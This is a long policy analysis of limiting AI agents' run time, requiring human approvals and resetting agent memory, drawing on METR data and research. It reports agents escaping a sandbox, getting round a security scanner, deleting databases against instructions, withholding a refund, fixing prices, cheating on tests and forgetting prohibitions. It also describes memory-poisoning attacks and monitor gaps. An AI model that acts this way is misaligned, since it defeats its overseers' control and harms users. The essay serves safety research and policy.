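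More importantly for required stops, none of the levels depends on how long an agent runs. If the theatre's agent uses only the tools in its harness, it is at the fourth level in both its first minute and its 32nd hour. The argument supports restricting what an agent can do, so the paper recommends reliable override systems and clear boundaries but doesn't propose a limit on run time.

A more permissive view is that agents should get more freedom as they prove reliable. A wide group of AI developers, academics and government institutes supports this view. The group met in Singapore in May 2026 and then published principles for managing agents. The tenth principle is that people should make decisions at defined points, because nobody can approve every action in a long and complex job. The choice of points depends on how risky, sensitive and reversible the next action is, and users can relax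 the approvals if an agent proves reliable.

This resembles how an employer treats a new member of staff, and it avoids both requiring approval for every action and trusting the agent with everything. But it is hard to know when an agent has proved itself. Suppose the theatre's manager reviews 300 batches of emails and finds no mistakes. If the batches are alike and independent, a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of batches) gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of batches would contain a mistake. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 batches without a mistake. Few users will ever collect enough evidence themselves to judge the risk of rare but serious failures.

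The record may also stop being relevant. An agent that has reliably sent receipts hasn't shown that it can merge accounts. If its provider replaces the underlying model, the manager's 300 reviews were of a system the theatre no longer uses. A rule based on earned autonomy would therefore need to specify which changes require an agent to return to closer supervision.

### The case against prescribing how people supervise

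Anthropic objects to compulsory approvals. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) concludes that it is too early to mandate specific ways for people and agents to interact. Anthropic's study of usage found that experienced users move away from approving each action and towards watching the agent and intervening. Anthropic argues that requiring them to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather policymakers ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in.

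Other companies that sell agents have taken similar positions in responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Anthropic and Perplexity, which is best known for its AI search engine, both warned of approval fatigue, in which overloaded reviewers become less attentive. AWS also warns its customers about this.

These companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, because customers are likely to buy less of a product that keeps interrupting them. Their argument may still be right, but Anthropic's evidence is narrower than its recommendation. It shows what users do, but not whether they catch more errors that way. It also comes overwhelmingly from programming, where, as Anthropic acknowledges, people can test the result before releasing it. The theatre can't withdraw an email once it has gone to 900 subscribers.

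The objection is also much stronger against some rules than others. Having to approve every action would exhaust the theatre's manager, who would face thousands of requests before Tuesday afternoon. A single review after the agent has made its plan, or an approval before a mass email, would not. Anthropic's recommendation still covers both, because they are "specific interaction patterns", but the fact that users tire of constant approvals is little evidence that they would tire of occasional ones.

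Anthropic's preferred test could be quite demanding. At three in the morning, when the agent finds the administrator's password, the manager is asleep and cannot step in. A regulator who took the test literally might require the theatre either to run a trajectory monitor overnight or to stop the agent until morning. The theatre could choose between them, which is an advantage over a fixed rule. But a regulator would find it much harder to check whether people can intervene effectively than whether an agent stopped at nine.

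Zittrain draws the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. He says new technologies seem to have two phases, one when it is too early to tell and one when it is too late to act. He would rather act in the first, because agents will be harder to label and control once they are everywhere. His argument is more convincing for technical standards, such as a step count that every harness can read, than for detailed rules on how people should review an agent's work. Engineers find it hard to add a common standard to millions of existing agents, but an organisation can change its review procedure in a week.

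Competition is also a reason not to leave the choice to each company. A software company that believes a rival is using agents to write code without supervision may feel forced to do the same to keep its customers, even if both companies would prefer to go more slowly. OpenAI raises this risk in a 2023 white paper but doesn't conclude that governments should require stops. If the description is accurate, voluntary stops will be least stable in the most competitive markets, and a rule that binds all the rivals would let each keep its reviewers without losing business to the others.

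### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Better evidence would narrow some of these disagreements. Time-outs and step limits make most sense if agents become more likely to go wrong as a run continues. If an agent is no more likely to fail in its thirtieth hour than in its second, a scheduled stop can still limit how long an error continues, but there is less reason to stop at hour twelve in particular. Evidence on how many errors reviewers catch would also help. If they miss most of them, even Schulman's well-informed approver adds delay and little protection. Anthropic's objection applies only to badly designed rules if reviewers catch many errors when the requests are few and clear.

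Evidence won't settle who should bear the burden of delay. The theatre manager loses time when the agent waits overnight for approval, but subscribers, who never agreed to the risk, suffer when it emails them about someone else's card. A manager could reasonably decide that the agent's speed is worth an occasional mistake, and a subscriber could just as reasonably disagree. Protecting jobs raises a similar question. Schulman treats it as a misuse of regulation in the case of subway conductors, but a union might regard it as a legitimate reason to keep a person in the loop.

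People also disagree about who should decide. Schulman would build the stop into the model, whereas Zittrain prefers a shared technical standard. Anthropic would leave the method of supervision largely to users and product designers. Under that approach, the theatre's manager and the agent's supplier would choose how closely anyone checks the merged records. The mother and daughter would have no say unless a legislature made the choice on their behalf.

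## Do agents go wrong more often the longer they run?

The case for limiting how long agents run depends largely on whether they become riskier as a run goes on, but arguments for limits often merge three claims. The weakest is that a longer run gives an agent more chances to fail. This is true, but ten one-hour runs give as many chances as one ten-hour run. A stronger claim is that each hour is riskier than the one before, which would make a run's length a reason to end it. The third is that damage builds up while nobody is looking, which is a good reason to check the work even if the agent doesn't become less reliable over time.

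### Hazard rates and half-lives

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant, an agent that has run for hours is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Radioactive atoms decay this way, so physicists describe them by a half-life, the time in which half of them decay. An agent with a constant hazard rate also has a half-life, the time it has a 50% chance of running without failing. If the half-life is h hours, the chance of running for t hours without failing is S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

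Suppose the theatre's agent has a half-life of 32 hours and its job also takes 32 hours. It has a 50% chance of finishing without a serious error, and would have a 25% chance if the job were twice as long. As long as it hasn't made a serious error, its risk of making one in the next hour stays at 2.1% throughout the job.

Many hazards change over time. Car parts wear out, so their hazard rises with age. Machines with factory defects tend to break early, so the hazard is lower for machines that survive their first month. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling such patterns, adds one number, k, to the formula: S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k). The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1.

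The table shows three imaginary agents. Each has a 50% chance of getting through 32 hours, but the risk falls at different times.

| Hazard | Risk of failing in hour 1 | In hour 13 | In hour 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 8.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Suppose the theatre replaces its agent with a fresh one after twelve hours. If the hazard rises over a run, the risk in the next hour drops from 2.0% to 0.4%. If the hazard is constant, the risk stays the same. If the hazard falls, the run limit raises the risk from 1.9% to 8.3%.

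A review can be worthwhile even with a constant hazard. Suppose the agent's first error spoils all its later work until the next review, which always finds the error. With one review at the end of each 24 hours, the agent spoils 5.3 hours of work on average. Adding a review at 12 hours reduces this to 2.9 hours. The extra review helps only because it finds errors sooner, so pausing and restarting the agent without anyone reading its work would not reduce the amount spoiled.

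### What METR's time horizon measures

Most of the data on how agents perform on longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people needed.

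The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent limited to eight hours of running time could attempt work that would take a person several days.

Repetition doesn't count towards the horizon either. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. The theatre's job is mostly a very short task repeated 12,000 times, and a short horizon might be enough if the records were independent. But the agent's merging rule links them, so one bad decision affects thousands of records.

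The horizons METR measures have grown quickly. In March 2025 the best model it had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By 2026 the test was too easy for some models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly forty times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

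The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. Most of the human times for the new set of tasks are estimates. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

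Models that can complete long tasks when a computer can mark the results may still be unreliable on other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on jobs its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who calculated that the time horizon for real work with an 80% success rate was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

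METR also counts failures to complete a task, which aren't the same as harm. An agent that gives up and reports a problem has failed the task but harmed nobody. If the theatre's agent finishes on time after using an administrator's password, METR might count that as a success, although it does check runs for cheating. So even with a perfect estimate of how the failure rate changes, a regulator wouldn't know how the rate of serious harm changes.

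### Does the hazard rise or fall?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which is that the hazard stays constant. He showed that a constant hazard fits METR's first data set of 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. We would expect this if a long task were a chain of small ones, with an independent chance of failing at each link and no way to recover. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

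If the hazard is constant, the longest task an agent can do with 80% reliability should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Ord could check this against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 15 minutes and 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which is close given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon would be only about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could do tasks of only about 35 minutes with 99% reliability.

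The constant-hazard model didn't fit people. Ord noted that they succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and at more than 20% of tasks lasting twelve hours. With a constant hazard, success at twelve hours would have been about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than he thought.) People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or the gap may arise because METR combined results from people with different abilities.

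In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted Weibull curves, in which a value of k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. It found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents fail less often per unit of work as they get further into a task. That would weaken the case for replacing agents at fixed intervals, since every replacement would have to get through the risky early stage again.

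But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't support that conclusion. The curve combines tasks of different difficulty, which can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of two hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. In the first two hours, 27% of runs fail. By hour eight, most runs on hard tasks have failed. The remaining runs are nearly all on easy tasks, and only 6.5% of them fail in the next two hours. The hazard appears to fall by three-quarters, although no agent has become more reliable. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

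Tasks seem to differ a great deal in how hard they are for agents. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If most results had been due to luck, far fewer tasks would have had the same result every time.

Zhao found that repeated runs can add to what the data show. Comparing pairs of runs with single runs on longer tasks should reveal whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a run. Suppose an agent attempts a four-hour task twice. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both attempts succeed equals its chance of completing one eight-hour task of the same kind, because both require eight hours without a failure. If the hazard rises, the agent is less likely to complete the eight-hour task than to succeed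 at both short ones, since the later hours are riskier, and if the hazard falls, it is more likely to.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older data set, covering models released up to November 2025, the hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models. Results from the newer data set were less consistent. The hazard again appeared to rise for three of the five strong models with enough data for the stricter version of the test, but none of ten strong models showed a clear rise when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks with measured human times.

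This is suggestive evidence of a rising hazard, but I wouldn't base a time limit on it. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent, and a fault in the testing equipment that spoiled several runs of one task could produce the same pattern. It also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. A task that takes a person eight hours may be more than twice as hard for an agent as one that takes four, even if the agent is as reliable at the end as at the beginning. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data can't separate these explanations.

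The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Difficulty rose much less between three minutes and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The failure rate per minute of human time can therefore change as tasks get longer, even if nothing about the agent changes.

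### Experiments on longer runs

A better test would keep the difficulty of each step fixed and lengthen the run. Sinha and colleagues came close to this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Later turns were no harder than earlier ones and required no planning, but accuracy still fell as the run went on.

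To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when their record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The length of the text alone didn't explain the effect, and larger models showed it too. This is good evidence that the risk of error rises after a first mistake, and a reason to clear an agent's record.

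However, models that reason before they answer mostly did not show this effect, and most agents now use them. The experiment may slightly overstate their resistance to it. A reasoning model can redo a sum from numbers it still has, but the theatre's agent can less easily reconsider its merging rule if compaction has removed the two birth dates.

Agents can also stray from the goal they were given, which researchers call goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them spend time on another goal as a step towards the first. All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more in settings that combined long periods of work with pressure to change course. The researchers linked this to the agents' growing tendency to repeat patterns as their context got longer, so an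 agent that had spent a long time on the intermediate goal might keep pursuing it.

Recent models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. The newer agents mostly kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the working record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted its behaviour instead of correcting it.

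That result matters for businesses that use a cheap model for routine work and a stronger one for difficult parts. The strong model might run for only five minutes and still continue a mistake that the cheap one made hours earlier. Limiting each agent's running time wouldn't help, because the mistake carries over in the record passed between them.

Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee. The work was simple, but a run could involve more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but every model failed in some runs, often after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order. In one run, a model decided to close the business, then tried to report the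 continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

These collapses are weaker evidence for limiting how long agents run than they first appear, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and the moment when the context window filled up. A collapse usually followed a particular misunderstanding from which the model didn't recover. A reset at that point might have rescued the business, but there was no obvious number of hours after which to schedule one.

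Newer models have done much better. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, simulates a full year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished the year with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. The model also promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, and in a version with several competing agents, it arranged to fix prices. Opus 4.6 was still pursuing its assigned goal when it did these things. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it took that instruction too literally. A shorter run would have left fewer refunds unpaid, but it probably wouldn't have made the model less willing to withhold them.

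The experiments show that agents can become less reliable during a run, mainly because their own record misleads them. These effects are smaller in newer models, at least in the forms researchers first measured. That weakens the case for writing a fixed time limit into law, since a limit based on 2025 models could already be wrong.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's experience with one of its own models is especially useful because laboratory tasks are safer and tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about distances between points on a plane. A limited number of employees then used the model for other work while OpenAI monitored it.

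One job was an internal test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a significantly better method. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. It was running in a sandbox meant to block outside access, but after an hour it found a weakness and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

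OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited the agent's work. OpenAI reports no harm from this, but it shows that stopping an agent afterwards can't always undo what it did. If the agent had published a customer's private data, anyone who had seen the data would still have known it after the page was closed.

On another job, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to retrieve them, though they were private. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the agent found a way around it. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. In both incidents, the agent tried different approaches until one got past the restrictions.

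OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time. They blocked forbidden actions and asked the user to approve sensitive ones. This worked poorly because an agent could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable, as the theatre's agent did while trying to get the administrator's password.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and gave users a better view of what the agent had done during a long session. It also retrained the model, because it had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. According to OpenAI, the retrained model stayed within its instructions for longer.

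This part of OpenAI's account most directly supports a rising hazard, because forgetting an instruction makes later hours riskier than earlier ones. But OpenAI doesn't report how much recall declined, after how many hours, or how much the training improved it. Its other examples are mainly about persistence. An agent that keeps trying for an hour will find more weaknesses than one that gives up after a minute, even if each attempt has the same chance of success.

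With lucky timing, GitHub's 59-minute limit might have stopped the agent just before it found its way out of the sandbox. Even then, the limit would have worked only if the next run had started without a record of the first hour's attempts, because an agent that resumes from a saved checkpoint can continue its search where it stopped.

OpenAI's main new safeguard is a trajectory monitor that checks for signs of the agent bypassing a restriction, regardless of how long the agent has been running. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then examines the work and decides whether to continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

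To test the safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few situations where the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The new system caught considerably more unwanted actions than the old one, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the agent looked for a resource that had disappeared by logging in to its user's other machines, and it tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it ran.

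I find this encouraging, but the test was weak. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of bad actions the system caught. It chose situations it already knew about and had used earlier failures to develop the safeguards, so the monitor may do less well against new kinds of misbehaviour. The agent also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions when OpenAI ran it again. Calling the missed command low in severity seems generous, unless the machine was running nothing important.

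OpenAI restored limited access and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is a short period, and the company was judging its own system. Still, the account gives a better reason for stops triggered by specific conditions than for a fixed time limit. The agent's behaviour was alarming because of where its actions were leading, and a monitor can look for that in the first ten minutes as well as in the tenth hour.

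### Harm that needs no long run

Some of the worst reported accidents happened very quickly. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that makes coding tools. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The project had been going for nine days, but the agent hadn't been running alone all that time, because Lemkin had been giving it instructions throughout. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from the ones customers rely on.

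A case from April 2026 was even faster. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was running in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had a problem with its login details during routine work and used credentials it found in an unrelated file. Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data.

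The two accidents show that a time limit can do little about an action that takes seconds. PocketOS would have needed a limit of less than nine seconds, whereas a required approval before deleting a database would have worked however long the agent had been running. But two accidents can't settle whether agents become more dangerous the longer they run. An agent might, for example, be more likely to ignore an instruction like Lemkin's after a long conversation.

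## What does clearing or limiting an agent's memory fix, and what does it break?

Resetting an agent's state, unlike stopping the agent, deletes some or all of its information. This can remove mistakes, planted instructions and bad habits, but also prohibitions the user set.

### Where an agent's information is kept

An agent keeps information mainly in the recent working record, the summary that compaction makes of the older part of that record, and persistent memory. In the theatre's case, the summary holds the merging rule and persistent memory holds the note about households.

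Clearing the context window removes both the recent record and the summary but leaves the note. Wiping persistent memory deletes the note but leaves the record and summary, so the agent keeps applying the merging rule until the run ends.

Agents also leave information in their surroundings. Suppose the agent wrote a script to merge duplicates and saved it on the shared drive. A new agent with no memory could find the script, assume it had been tested and run it. In software projects, code, comments and task lists can all preserve an earlier agent's decisions after a reset.

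Engineers rely on clearing an agent's memory to keep long jobs going. In what Anthropic calls a context reset, a fresh agent starts with an empty context window and a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps. If the old agent puts its mistaken merging rule in that file, the new agent starts with the same mistake.

### What a reset can fix

Anthropic introduced context resets to improve performance, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early when it seemed to be running out of context. Resets fixed this after compaction had failed to. When Anthropic used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone, and *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight". A legal requirement based on the older model's weakness would have lost its purpose after one change of model.

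Persistent memory can also become less reliable as it grows. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured this with a benchmark, AgingBench. They gave ten memory systems 50 sessions of simulated conversation, planted facts in them, changed some later, and asked about the facts at ten points.

The researchers distinguish four kinds of ageing. In compression ageing, a system loses details when it summarises or rewrites its memory. In interference ageing, the right fact is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out. In revision ageing, the agent answers with an old value after a fact has changed. Maintenance ageing follows an event such as replacing the model that writes the memory.

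Systems that avoided one kind of memory failure often had another. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, a system that stored every conversation and searched it lost no facts, but by the last session it gave outdated answers for 54% of the facts that had changed. A system that kept rewriting its memory to fit a fixed length gave outdated answers for only 4% of the changed facts, but it had lost 97% of all facts.

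Deleting old and competing entries would help the system that stores everything. A full wipe would lose every fact, which is worse than any ageing Zhu and colleagues recorded. They didn't test wipes, and their maintenance test only swapped one model for another. Serious decline also isn't inevitable. When Claude Haiku 5.5 kept its own notes, it lost 1% of the facts and gave outdated answers about 4% of the facts that had changed. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, lost 76% when it kept its own notes.

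Users may not notice the decline. When the researchers gave agents tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to the user's gym, agents that got the fact wrong usually still produced a draft that looked finished. Only a minority asked the user. This is a good reason to check an agent's memory regularly, but a weaker reason to delete it regularly.

Attacks are a stronger reason to delete memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied documents designed to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The false memory can go unused until a later conversation, when the document is no longer there to raise suspicion. For example, an assistant might come to believe that its user always wants exported files sent to a particular address, which belongs to the attacker.

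When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to change its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. The researchers also estimated how often attacks would succeed from start to finish, using a separate program to choose which memories to load. Attacks on agents' actions succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model, when the later task was on a related subject, and at most 5% of the time when it was not. Instructions not to store such memories protected some models well but failed on others, especially after the researchers adapted the attack.

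Clearing the context window doesn't remove a false memory held in the persistent store. Wiping the store does, unless copies exist elsewhere. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content through long series of tasks in five memory systems and found all five susceptible. An agent that acts on a planted entry may also write its content into new entries when it records what it has done, so deleting only the original leaves those copies in place.

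Copying also weakens expiry dates. If memories last 30 days and the agent copies a false one on day 29, the copy will last until day 59, and the agent may copy it again before then. To prevent this, a system would have to give each copy the expiry date of its source.

### Can a reset break a bad habit?

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another and whether they keep cheating on new tasks. The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Some agents could see a shared record of a teammate cheating and an automatic check accepting the result.

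In one experiment, agents started a second problem in the same conversation but with an empty shared record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the corresponding cheating rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

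The habit therefore seems to persist mainly through the conversation, which a reset clears. This is the most direct evidence for resets, but it comes from one model and one kind of programming problem. The reset only returned the agents to their usual behaviour, and about a third still cheated.

A reset won't help much if the new agent opens the same shared record. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that then read it, 59 cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. If it did, companies that run teams of agents would have more reason to clean up the shared record than to restart each agent on a schedule. The choice of model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments.

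### How agents lose their instructions

Compaction can make an agent forget what it must not do. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, had them do a long stretch of routine work, and then asked for something the rule forbade. One rule was never to email anyone outside the company, and the later request was to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

No model broke the rule while the rule was still in the context window, but after a single compaction, models broke it 30% of the time. The difference came from whether the compaction summary kept the rule. In the five models for which Chen checked this with an AI judge, there were no violations when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. In a separate test, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

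Compaction raised violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a spending limit or an approved region for servers, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by six points, because models often refuse requests to break these rules anyway. A theatre's rule about whom it may email is among the more vulnerable ones, since nothing in a model's training would suggest it.

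Chen made the summaries very short. With a longer limit of 300 words, the summaries kept 88% of the rules and violations fell to 7%. So the 30% figure shouldn't be expected in every product, but Chen found the same mechanism in widely used software for building agents.

In the same experiment, models that Chen never told about the rule did what it forbids 47% of the time. An agent restarted without its instructions is in much the same position, so a mandatory full reset could make violations more common than compaction does, unless the harness reloads the rules.

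Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported a failure of this kind in February 2026. Yue had asked an agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and in Yue's account, quoted by Willison, the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer it was running on.

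The cause is less certain than retellings suggest. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and acknowledged that some might have remained. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. If the agent lost the instruction, that would be consistent with Chen's results, but it wouldn't explain why the agent ignored new messages to stop.

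### Corrections, approvals and evidence

A reset removes corrections along with errors. Suppose the theatre's manager discovers the merging rule on Monday evening and tells the agent to compare birth dates as well. If the harness clears the working record at midnight and restarts the agent from the original request, the correction disappears, and the agent may adopt the same rule again.

An agent that forgets an approval usually loses only the time it takes to ask again. Forgetting a refusal is worse. If a manager has turned down a mass email, an agent that has forgotten this may propose it again to a colleague who doesn't know why the manager said no. If the harness doesn't require approval for emails, the agent may send it without asking.

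Investigators also need the record that a reset would delete. Without it, the theatre might find a merged account but be unable to tell which rule caused the merge or how many other accounts that rule affected. Anthropic's service for hosting agents avoids this problem by logging everything that happens and storing the log outside the context window. New events can only be added to the end of the log, and a fresh harness can use it to resume after a crash.

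However, the agent can also read that log and recover what the reset removed. This is useful after a crash, but it defeats the purpose of the reset if the log contains a hostile instruction. A reset meant for safety would therefore have to keep the full log for investigators while stopping the agent from reading the suspect part.

### DeChant's four principles

Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, considered this conflict before most agents had much memory. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is about records of particular events an agent has taken part in, not general facts or skills.

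DeChant argues that such memories create four risks. An agent could keep track of what it had told people, which would make a long deception easier to sustain. It could retain private information that its user wanted it to forget. It could also misapply an earlier experience. For example, a household robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might later walk into the neighbour's flat to get some, without understanding that the owner had asked first. An agent might also learn when safety checks happen and what they cover, and use that knowledge to evade them.

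There is little evidence for the first risk. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude form of memory, and the result may have more to do with reasoning than with remembering past events.

DeChant argues that memory can also make agents safer. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so people will rely on records to monitor it and explain its actions. Information about an agent's own past is also easier to withhold from it than public knowledge, which it could look up online.

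DeChant therefore proposes four principles:

1. Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add or delete memories.
3. Memories should be in a form that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their memories.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and keeping them intact. If the theatre's manager can delete the note about households, they can also delete evidence of their own bad instruction. A protected log would help, because the manager could then edit the memory the agent uses while the original record stayed available to investigators. But the log would also keep private information that the user wanted to erase.

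DeChant's ban on memory editing by agents conflicts with current practice, which can let an agent update its memory automatically. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming" for hosted agents, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories and curates the memories (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that users choose how often this happens and whether the updates are automatic.

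Following the rule could also make agents less reliable. In AgingBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 did very well when it maintained its own notes, while systems that kept every version of a fact often returned an old one. A reasonable compromise would let an agent propose a replacement for an outdated note while the harness keeps the original in a log the agent can't change.

### Alternatives to wiping everything

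Prohibitions need the most protection, and protecting them adds little overhead. Chen tested a method called pinning, in which the harness stores the rules separately and puts them back, word for word, after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

A pinned rule can still fail because it is only text that the model reads. When Chen added a recent, fake operator message cancelling the rule, violations rose to 17%. Warning the model that such messages couldn't override the rule only reduced violations to 10%. Building important prohibitions into the tools is safer. If the theatre's email tool blocks certain addresses, the agent can't use it to email them, whatever it remembers.

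Expiry dates suit information that goes out of date, and they limit how long an unnoticed error can last, but they work poorly for facts that stay important and seldom come up. In *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, Frazier and Joseph (2025) imagine an agent that has forgotten its user's peanut allergy and orders a lunch that puts the user in hospital. A safer system would set expiry dates by type of information and ask the user before deleting anything about health or a prohibition.

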